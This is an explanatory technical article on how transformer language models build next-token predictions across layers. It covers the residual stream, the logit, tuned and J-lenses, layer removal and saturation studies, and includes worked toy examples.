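# How large language models refine token predictions across layers, and which layers are essential

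## How a transformer builds one prediction across its layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers and produce the probabilities after the last one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives a range of 12 to 96 layers or more for the depth of the stack.

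Every layer outputs vectors of the same size as those it receives. A researcher can therefore stop after any layer, convert its output vector into a provisional prediction, and follow how that prediction changes with depth. A researcher can also remove a layer and measure how much worse the model gets. Because of the transformer's arithmetic, these two procedures may pick out different layers, so the model may not need the layer at which the right word becomes the top prediction.

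### From text to probabilities

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector for each input token and adds information about the token's position. These vectors had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and have thousands in large current models. Each layer then modifies the vector at every position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called the hidden state. The model turns the hidden state at the last position after the final layer into a prediction of the next token.

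A layer, also called a transformer block, has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and the key of every earlier position. It then scales these scores, converts them into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to sum the value vectors. Another matrix brings the result back to the width of the hidden state. Each layer runs several of these attention units, called heads, in parallel. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb after "cabinet" has to be plural to agree with "keys", and only attention can bring that information to the position where the model predicts the verb.

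The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that makes it wider (2,048 numbers in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer.

Normalization keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many other recent models use a variant called RMSNorm. It skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In most current models, each sublayer normalizes its own copy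 of the hidden state before working on it and leaves the original unnormalized.

After the last layer the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that token w with logit z(w) receives

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over all tokens v.

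Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing.

### The last hidden state is a sum

Let h(l) be the hidden state after l layers, so that h(0) is the embedding, and let a(l) and m(l) be the attention output and the feed-forward output of the next layer. That layer then performs the update

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l))) and m(l) = FeedForward(Norm(h(l) + a(l))). Some models run the two sublayers in parallel, both on h(l), but the additions stay the same. Applying the update L times gives

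h(L) = h(0) + (a(0) + m(0)) + (a(1) + m(1)) + … + (a(L−1) + m(L−1)).

The last hidden state is the embedding plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the name "residual stream" for this running total. The paper describes the stream as a channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. That result stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

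Multiplication by the unembedding matrix distributes over a sum, so each token's logit is also a sum, with one contribution from the embedding and one from every sublayer. Ferrando and colleagues write out this sum in full. The embedding's contribution is what would remain if the model had no layers. It can depend only on the current token, and Elhage and colleagues observe that it often helps to represent common word pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

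The final normalization complicates this slightly because its divisor depends on the whole sum. Once a model has processed a prompt, the divisor is known, so one can treat it as a constant when splitting up the logits. But if a layer's output changes, the divisor changes too and rescales every other contribution.

The last hidden state is a plain sum only in some transformer designs, including the one most language models use. The pre-norm design described above normalizes each sublayer's input, computing x + f(Norm(x)). *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) lists GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA among the models that use it. The original transformer was post-norm. It computed Norm(x + f(x)), so every sublayer rescaled the entire accumulated state, and the last hidden state was not a plain sum. A model can also keep the sum if it normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it, as OLMo 2 does with x +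 Norm(f(x)) (*LayerRoPE*, 2026).

Two recent open model families do depart from the plain sum. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's model carries several residual streams side by side and updates them by

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)),

where A combines the streams into one input for the layer F, C distributes the output back over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. Each layer's output therefore passes through the mixing matrices of all the layers above it. The departure is partial, at least in the smaller version of the model: *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that in layers 22 to 42 of its 43 layers the mixing matrix stays close to the identity, which leaves the streams almost as they were. Kimi K3, which Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes, uses attention residuals instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues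 (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, proposed these because a sum with fixed unit weights keeps growing with depth and dilutes what each layer adds. Their replacement lets a layer take a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. Removing a layer from such a model needs a fresh definition, since one has to decide what happens to the weight that the missing output would have received. Research on intermediate predictions and layer removal comes mostly from open models of 124 million to 70 billion parameters that use the plain sum.

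### Decoding early and removing a layer

Since h(l) has the same width as h(L), the final normalization and the unembedding can also be applied to h(l). The logit lens uses this to decode the sum after l layers as if it were the final one. The technique suits pre-norm models because no normalization step transforms the residual stream itself between layer l and the final normalization. In post-norm models, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes, an intermediate state would still have to pass through a series of normalization steps before reaching the output space.

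The logit lens can be applied to a middle layer's hidden state, but the result is not necessarily meaningful. The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to arguments that infer the lens's validity from the additive architecture. A late hidden state is a sum of earlier contributions, but each contribution is a nonlinear function of the state before it, so the architecture does not force a middle layer to represent its prediction in a form the unembedding can decode. Residual connections may make it easy for training to find solutions in which middle layers do this. The essay seems right that whether training has found such a solution in a given model is an empirical question.

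The same addition makes it possible to remove a layer. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) explain in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* that a module with a skip connection computes f(x) + x, so removing the module leaves x. The next layer still receives a vector of the right size, which contains the embedding and the output of every earlier layer. In a network without skip connections, nothing would reach the next layer, and removing any layer would break the model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, remove a layer by setting the state after it equal to the state before it.

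Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the rest of the model can still run when one layer is removed. But the removal may change the final state by something other than that layer's term, because every later layer now receives a different input and may produce a different output.

### A worked example with three tokens

Comparing predictions at different depths requires a few measures. The top-1 token is the most probable token. A token's rank is its position in the vocabulary sorted from most to least probable, starting at 1. Entropy, −Σ p(w) log p(w), measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one token has all of it. The KL divergence, Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)), measures how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p, and is zero when they are equal. In the example, p is the model's final prediction and the logarithms are natural.

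A toy model has a vocabulary of only "the", "Paris" and "Rome", hidden states of two numbers, and no normalization. Its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 0.5) for "Rome", so the logit of "the" is the first number of the hidden state, the logit of "Paris" is the second, and the logit of "Rome" is half the second. For a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the embedding gives the start state (1, 0), and three layers then add (0, 0.8), (−0.5, 1.2) and (0, 1).

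| State decoded | Hidden state | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" | Entropy | KL divergence from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| After layer 2 | (0.5, 2) | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| After layer 3 | (0.5, 3) | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Final state without layer 2 | (1, 1.8) | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.14 |

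Readers can check the row for layer 2 by hand. After that layer, the logits are 0.5, 2 and 1, and their exponentials are 1.65, 7.39 and 2.72. These add up to 11.76, so the token with logit 2 has a probability of 7.39/11.76, or 0.63.

"Paris" overtakes "the" at layer 2. The KL divergence also falls from 0.44 to 0.05 there, which is most of its remaining drop. Entropy, by contrast, rises at layer 1, as "Paris" catches up with "the" and the distribution becomes more even. The prediction is already moving towards its final form at that layer, so an intermediate prediction can get better while becoming less certain.

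Removing layer 2 does not change the prediction, even though that is the layer where "Paris" overtakes "the". If layer 3's output is held fixed at (0, 1), the final state without layer 2 is (1, 1.8), and "Paris" is still the top token with a probability of 0.54. The gap between the logits of "Paris" and "the" starts at −1, and the three layers add 0.8, 1.7 and 1.0 to it, so it ends at 2.5. Without layer 2 it ends at 0.8, because layers 1 and 3 together add enough to make it positive. Removing only layer 1 or only layer 3 would also leave "Paris" as the prediction.

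Whether the removal did harm depends on the measure. The top-1 token is still "Paris", so a test that scores only the top answer would show no loss. But the probability of "Paris" fell from 0.77 to 0.54, which a test based on probabilities would detect. Calling a layer essential therefore means little unless we specify the measure and the task.

The example leaves out normalization, which would divide the final state by its root mean square. This would lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.77 to 0.55 but keep the tokens in the same order, because it scales all three logits by the same positive factor. Holding layer 3 fixed is a more serious simplification. Suppose that layer 3 adds (0, 1) only if the second number in its input is above 1. In the intact model that number is 2, so layer 3 still adds (0, 1). Without layer 2 the number is 0.8, so layer 3 adds nothing, the final state is (1,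 0.8), and "the" wins by 0.42 to 0.35. Layer 2 is now essential, even though the table's first four rows have not changed. A later layer could also do the opposite and add more when "Paris" is weak, a form of compensation called self-repair.

A layer can also matter without changing the decoded prediction. If the hidden state had a third number that the unembedding multiplied by zero, a layer that wrote only to that number would leave all the decoded probabilities unchanged. But if layer 3 depended on that number to produce its (0, 1), removing the earlier layer would change the answer. Elhage and colleagues found that in real models, token embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for layers to pass information to one another.

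## Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

Researchers have three main tools for decoding the hidden state after a middle layer. The logit lens, introduced in the previous section, decodes the hidden state without correcting it. The tuned lens first applies a correction that researchers train separately for each layer. The J-lens, the newest, applies a correction computed from the model's derivatives. The three lenses can give different tokens for the same hidden state, so what a model appears to predict at layer 20 depends partly on the lens.

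### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. For the hidden state h(l) after l layers, it computes

LogitLens(h(l)) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l))),

where Norm is the model's final normalization and W is its unembedding matrix. To use it, a researcher runs the model once on a text, saves the hidden state at every position after every layer, and puts each one through this formula. The result is a grid with a column for each position and a row for each layer, and every cell holds a full distribution over the vocabulary. Charts usually show only the top-1 token in each cell, with a colour for its logit, its rank or its KL divergence from the final prediction.

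The model's actual output is softmax(W · Norm(h(l) + the outputs of all later layers)). The logit lens sets the outputs of the later layers to zero, so a reading after layer 20 is exactly what the model would output with every later layer removed.

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The decoded distributions moved gradually towards the final one and often came close to it long before the last layer. By the middle layers the token that would eventually win was usually near the top of the ranking, even if it was not yet first. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Some of the wrong guesses were sensible: after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model passed through "oreceptor"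 on its way to "oregressive".

Other predictions appeared very late. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers, even though the model could have copied it from the first occurrence of the phrase.

The post also claimed that the input token vanishes from the hidden state almost immediately. Measured by KL divergence from the final output, the distribution after the first layer already looked more like the output than the input. Commenters replied that KL divergence is not a true distance and suggested measuring from the input as well. By that measure, the jump at the first layer was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. nostalgebraist added these results to the post. They weaken the original claim considerably, since a token ranked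 500th in a vocabulary of that size has left a clear trace.

### Why the logit lens fails in some models

*interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model on which the logit lens would not work. The model performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotation loses no information, but the unembedding works only on numbers in a different arrangement.

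The three-token model from the previous section illustrates this. After layer 2, its hidden state was (0.5, 2), which decodes to "Paris" with a probability of 0.63. Suppose instead that layer 2 leaves the same two numbers in reverse order, (2, 0.5), and layer 3 adds (−1.5, 2.5). The final state is still (0.5, 3), so the model gives "Paris" the same probability as before, 0.77. But the logit lens after layer 2 gives "the" a probability of 0.72 and "Paris" 0.16. A researcher who trusted this reading would conclude that the model had not yet computed the answer, even though only the order of the two numbers had changed.

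nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids such changes of coordinates. One is the skip connections, which by default leave the numbers where they are. The other is weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights, which makes many small changes cheaper than one large change. Both are tendencies, and training can go another way.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documented failures of the logit lens in several model families. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in an extended version that runs the model's last layer before decoding. On BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible next word.

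Belrose and colleagues also measured the logit lens's bias, meaning its tendency to give some tokens too much or too little probability on average. They averaged the lens's distribution over many positions in many texts, did the same for the model's final distribution, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens could still be wrong at individual positions, but the two averages would match. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

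This bias makes it harder to follow a prediction through the layers. If the lens gives a certain token too low a probability at every middle layer, that token's measured probability will rise towards the final layer in text after text. Some of that rise comes from the lens, and it is impossible to tell how much from the readings alone.

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to a few causes. The logit lens leaves out the average of what later layers add, which may be far from zero. Hidden states also tend to have a few dimensions with very large variance, which are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the hidden state from there on. After the researchers removed them, the correlations among the remaining dimensions still became less similar the further apart two layers were. The final layer often differed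 sharply from those before it, and the unembedding fits the final layer's format.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to translate the hidden state before decoding it. Their tuned lens is

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)),

where A(l) is a square matrix and b(l) a vector, and each layer has its own pair. A multiplication followed by an addition is known as an affine map. The matrix can undo a change of coordinates. In the toy model with the reversed numbers, a matrix that swaps them back would restore the reading of 0.63 for "Paris". The vector can stand in for whatever the later layers add on average.

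To train the map, they froze the language model, ran it on ordinary text, and adjusted A(l) and b(l) to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution, averaged over positions. The map started as the identity, so before training the tuned lens was the same as the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 66 million in total. A full set of lenses for one model took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

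The tests covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters. The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the actual next token; lower is better. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every test. Its perplexity generally fell from layer to layer, and varied less than the logit lens's between separately trained models of the same family. The tuned lens also greatly reduced the systematic preference for certain tokens on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

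Low bias is a weak result by itself, because a lens that did not use the hidden state and always gave the model's average distribution would have zero bias. Such a lens would have high perplexity, however. The tuned lens's perplexity falls steadily over the layers, which shows that it gets information from later hidden states that it could not get from earlier ones.

A map trained for one layer usually also worked on neighbouring layers, with modestly worse results. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general web text, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of assistant conversations, Belrose and colleagues found no significant difference between the two lenses.

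A lens could match the model's final output while relying on different parts of the hidden state than the model does. For example, it could use an incidental correlation that the later layers ignore. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changed the tuned lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They erased a direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with its average over a dataset, rather than with zero, which can be an abnormal value and do damage. They then erased the same directions while the model was running and measured the change in its final output.

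In Pythia 410M at layer 18, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and little on the model, so there was no sign that the lens relied on anything the model doesn't use. However, even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, which suggests that the model also depends on parts of the hidden state that hardly affect the lens.

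They also tested whether the lens output and the final output change in the same way. For each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions, replaced their content with content from another randomly chosen text, and compared which tokens gained and lost probability in the two outputs. The changes matched more closely in later layers, and at every layer the match was somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both experiments used small models and averaged over a lot of text. They support using the tuned lens to read intermediate predictions, but they do not show that the model used the token in any particular cell of the grid.

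### How a lens differs from a probe

Before lenses became common, researchers usually studied hidden states by training probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a label supplied by the researcher, such as the part of speech of the current word. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a large body of work from 2016 to 2019 that used probes to catalogue the information in hidden states, and they warn that the presence of information must still be interpreted carefully. A probe with enough capacity can learn the task itself, and its accuracy then reflects its own training as well as the model's hidden state.

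The logit lens avoids this completely because it adds no trained parts; its vocabulary and decoding matrix both come from the model. The tuned lens is an intermediate case, and Belrose and colleagues call it a probe. It has trained parameters, but it keeps the model's unembedding and is trained to match the model's own output. If the model is about to give a wrong answer, training rewards the lens for giving the same wrong answer. Training a probe on correct answers would instead reward it for finding the right one, whether or not the model uses it.

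The tuned lens is also much smaller than a probe that learns a new unembedding for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, the affine map has about 2.6 million parameters per layer, compared with about 80 million for a new unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found that such unembeddings needed considerably more training and often still ended up with worse perplexity.

### The J-lens

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a lens with a different aim. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find concepts that a model has in its hidden state and could put into words, even if they are not the next token. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is

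JLens(h(l)) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) · h(l))).

J(l) is a Jacobian, a square matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes at layer l affect the model's final hidden state. Each entry gives the change in one number of that state per unit of change in one number of h(l). The matrix differs from prompt to prompt, so it is averaged over about a thousand text samples. Within each sample, the average covers all positions where the change could be made, and the effects on that position and every later one. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

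The J-lens has no added vector b(l) and is not trained to match the model's final distribution. It counts effects on later positions, so a token can score highly when the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce that token several words later. Averaging over contexts is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the way the model happens to use a concept in one prompt.

In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to answer a question in two steps, with "Mars" as the unspoken middle step and "red" as the answer. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58 percent of the model's depth it gave only meaningless fragments. The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38 percent of the depth onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. A tuned lens is trained to predict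 the model's final output, and in this case that prediction hid the intermediate step.

They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted token. They scored each lens by how near the top it ranked the concept at any layer. The table gives these scores and each lens's agreement with the model's next-token distribution.

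| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map applied before decoding | None | A · h + b | J · h |
| Where the map comes from | No map needed | Training to match the final output | Average of the model's derivatives |
| Agreement with the final next-token distribution | Middle, at most depths | Best | Worst, at most depths |
| Recovery of unspoken intermediate concepts | Second | Third | First |

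The J-lens outperformed the logit lens modestly on two of the six sets, including the two-step questions, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor agreement with the next token as a feature, since they did not design it to predict the output. That seems fair, but it makes the J-lens the wrong choice for studying when a next-token prediction forms. They also say the logit lens captures much of the same content and remains very useful in practice.

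An informal attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) failed. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's final choice of token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with the J-lens ahead by a single rank at the remaining layer. Using more data for the averages did not change this. The result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens is worst at matching the next token.

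The same attempt also scored the lenses on the tokens one to five positions further ahead, and the J-lens did worse there too. This result is harder to explain, because the J-lens includes effects on later positions by design. The cause may be the size of the model or the amount of data, since the attempt averaged over 30 to 150 text samples instead of a thousand. The amount of data is a weak explanation, because on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as few as ten samples were enough for the J-lens to beat both rivals at finding intermediate concepts. The attempt did not test for intermediate concepts, where the J-lens is claimed to have its advantage, so it leaves open whether that advantage exists in models as small as GPT-2.

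The attempt also showed that a lens can get a good ranking score while using almost no information from the hidden state, because common tokens are often correct. When the experimenter set all but the largest 1 percent of the entries in J(l) to zero, the J-lens had the best ranking score at 7 of 11 layers. But its top token across all 60 prompts was always one of just nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

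### What a trained lens can add

The same worry applies to the tuned lens. If a layer holds little information about the next token, training will still fit the lens to make the best prediction it can, and that prediction may come from what the lens learned rather than from the layer.

Suppose that a lens minimizes the average KL divergence from the model's final predictions, but has to give the same distribution for three prompts because it cannot distinguish them. The model's final predictions give 0.7 to "Paris" for the first prompt, "dog" for the second and "blue" for the third, and 0.3 to "the" for all three. The best single distribution is the mean of these predictions, which gives "the" 0.3 and each of the other words about 0.23. The lens therefore ranks "the" first for every prompt, although it is not the model's top prediction for any of them.

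In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used tuned lenses on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that very common tokens dominate the readings in early layers. They interpret these tokens as guesses that the model makes before it has gathered much context. A serious concern with this interpretation is that the lens may instead have learned to predict common tokens by default because they were so frequent in its training data.

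Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for bias in the tuned lens. First, they compared the probability that the lens gives to common tokens at each layer with the probability that the model's final layer gives them, and found the two comparable. Second, they trained new tuned lenses in which common tokens contributed less often to the updates. Even when they cut the updates for the most frequent token by a factor of 1,000, that token was still the top prediction overwhelmingly often in early layers. They conclude that this pattern reflects the information in the early hidden states and is not a bias of the lens.

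The retraining test rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the token dominates only because the lens received so many updates for it. It may not rule out the version in the example above, where "the" comes first because it has some probability in every context and a lens with little information does best by predicting the average across contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A(l) is close to the identity. When they removed the vector b(l), the tuned lens's readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. Since b(l) is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens's advantage at these depths comes from a correction that does not depend on the input. The split may differ in the four models that Gupta and colleagues studied, which did not include this one. Comparing the full tuned lens with one trained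 with only b(l) would show how much the matrix adds at each layer, and would take little compute on any model.

Under both interpretations, early layers lack contextual information, which is how Gupta and colleagues explain the common tokens. The interpretations differ on whether the model represents a guess such as "the" at that depth, or represents no particular next token and the lens supplies one. The retraining test alone does not seem able to settle this.

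### Present, decodable or used

If a lens shows "Paris" after layer 20, a reader may draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the hidden state contains information about Paris, that a linear map can extract it, or that the model uses it to produce its answer.

Information is present in a layer's hidden states if a decoder of any complexity can recover it from hidden states outside its training data, and does so better than a control without access to the hidden states. Finding that information is present is informative only if the decoder is restricted to one position or has to be simple. A transformer's computation is deterministic until it samples a token, so the remaining layers can always recover the final prediction perfectly from the hidden states at all positions. In this sense, the final prediction is present from the embeddings onwards.

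Linear decodability limits the decoder to an affine map. The tuned lens can provide evidence of it if its map works on new text and beats a map that gives the same output for every input. A successful logit lens reading supports a narrower claim, that the information is already in the coordinates the unembedding uses. If the logit lens fails, the information may still be linearly decodable, as it was in GPT-Neo and BLOOM. If the tuned lens fails too, the information may still be there in a nonlinear form.

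To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*, a paper about a teaching tool for non-experts, that the top token at one layer may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. Their tool lets users try activation patching, which copies a hidden state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In their example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they copy the hidden state at the word "Tower" after layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the model answers "Paris" instead.

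The logit lens ranks "France" first for this hidden state and "Paris" only third. The top token was therefore a poor guide to the state's effect, although the lens output was relevant. Copying the state was enough to change the answer, but the patch doesn't show which part of the state caused the change, because it replaced the whole state, including everything the lens doesn't capture.

A more selective intervention changes only the directions that a lens associates with particular tokens. In the J-lens, each vocabulary token has its own direction v at each layer, given by its row of the matrix W · J(l). To exchange one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix V, find the coordinates c of the hidden state along them, and compute

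h(new) = h + V · (swap(c) − c),

where swap(c) exchanges the two coordinates. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer". After they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Over 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88 percent of trials.

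This experiment is fairly weak evidence, because J-lens directions are chosen by their average effect on the model's output, so a push along the direction for "Rugby" would be expected to produce "Rugby". Better evidence comes from questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The researchers swapped the concept in that step for another and checked whether the model's top answer changed to match. It did so more often with J-lens directions than with those of the logit lens or the tuned lens, in all three model sizes tested. Since the new answer is a different word from the one swapped in, the later layers must have computed it from the new concept.

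## When a prediction first appears and when it settles

Applying a lens after every layer gives one top token per layer for each position in a text. To compare thousands of positions, researchers summarize each sequence of top tokens with a few numbers. The first-arrival layer is the first layer at which a given token, usually the correct one, is the top prediction. The settling layer is the first layer after which the top prediction no longer changes. If the model ends on the correct token, the refinement depth is the number of layers between that token's first-arrival layer and the settling layer.

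In an invented example, a 12-layer model has to complete "The capital of Australia is". The word "the" leads by no more than 0.03 for the first five layers. The table shows the lens's readings from layer 5 on.

| Layer | Top token | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "the" | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 6 | "Canberra" | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 7 | "Sydney" | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 8 | "Sydney" | 0.29 | 0.33 |
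| 9 | "Canberra" | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10 | "Canberra" | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 11 | "Canberra" | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 12 | "Canberra" | 0.84 | 0.06 |

"Canberra" leads at layer 6, falls behind at layers 7 and 8, and leads again from layer 9 on. Its first-arrival layer is 6, its settling layer is 9, and its refinement depth is 3.

The probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.38 after layer 9 to 0.84 after layer 12. "Canberra" is already the top token after layer 9, so the last three layers don't change the answer of a system that always outputs the top token, but a system that samples from the distribution would answer "Canberra" 84 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 38 percent after layer 9.

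Refinement depth is sensitive to a single early reading. If "Canberra" had also led by chance at layer 2, the depth would be 7, even with the rest of the trace unchanged. The settling layer avoids this problem, but finding it requires running the remaining layers. "Canberra" leads by 0.04 at layer 6 and by 0.07 at layer 9, and we can tell which lead lasts only from the later layers. A prediction can also settle on a wrong answer, as this one would have if "Sydney" had kept the lead it held at layer 7.

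### Saturation events

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call the point where the final token becomes the top prediction and stays there a "saturation event". They counted these events by layer for 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text in a 24-layer GPT-2 and in WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Adding up their counts for each quarter of the layers gives the following shares.

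| Where the prediction settles | GPT-2, 24 layers | WikiLM, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the layers | 6% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 6% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 15% | 19% |
| Last quarter | 73% | 46% |
| At the very last layer (included in the last quarter) | 34% | 15% |

In GPT-2, a third of the predictions still changed at the last layer. WikiLM had a second cluster of events in its lower layers, with 14 percent at layer 3 alone. Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 settles later because it spreads the computation over more layers, but the two models also differ in training data and vocabulary, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

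Geva and colleagues also examined how the model's final prediction becomes the top-ranked token. The output of a feed-forward sublayer is a sum of thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding gives how much it raises or lowers each token's logit. They took the ten largest contributions in a layer and compared their effects on tokens that were taking the lead for good and tokens that were losing it. In GPT-2, the most favourable of the ten contributions averaged 8.5 for a token taking the lead and 4.0 for a token losing it. The average over all ten was 1.3 for a token taking the lead and 0.1 for a token losing it. Since the ten contributions together hardly lower the logit of a token losing the lead, it seems to lose the lead because a few strong contributions raise another token above it.

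### The order in which lower places settle

Once the top token has settled, later layers can still rearrange the tokens below it. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, studied this by defining a settling layer for each place in the ranking, the first layer from which the token in that place stays the same. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles. They kept only the positions where the top token had settled by 85 percent of the model's depth, so that some layers remained for the lower-ranked tokens to settle.

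On average, the top-ranked prediction settled first, followed by the second through fifth in order, and each step was statistically significant. The same order appeared in the image classifier ViT-L/16 on 5,000 pictures. It held for only the top three predictions in the speech recognition model Whisper-large, and for the top four in an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL with random weights.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of separate tasks, fixing one place in the ranking before moving on to the next. They support this with a simple classifier trained to tell from a GPT-2 XL hidden state which place the model was working on. The classifier was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

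Much of this order may come from how settling is defined and how logits are spaced. When two tokens swap first and second place, both places change at the same layer, so second place cannot have settled before first. Second place can settle earlier only if, in a single layer, a third token takes first place and the old leader drops below the runner-up. Logits are also usually further apart at the top of the ranking than lower down, so a small late change can reorder fourth and fifth place without changing first place. Both points apply equally to a model with random weights. Lioubashevski and colleagues used a strict statistic that counts ties as failures and compared it with shuffled data. But shuffling the settling layers also removes the link between neighbouring places, so the comparison does not rule out that the order comes from the definition and the spacing.

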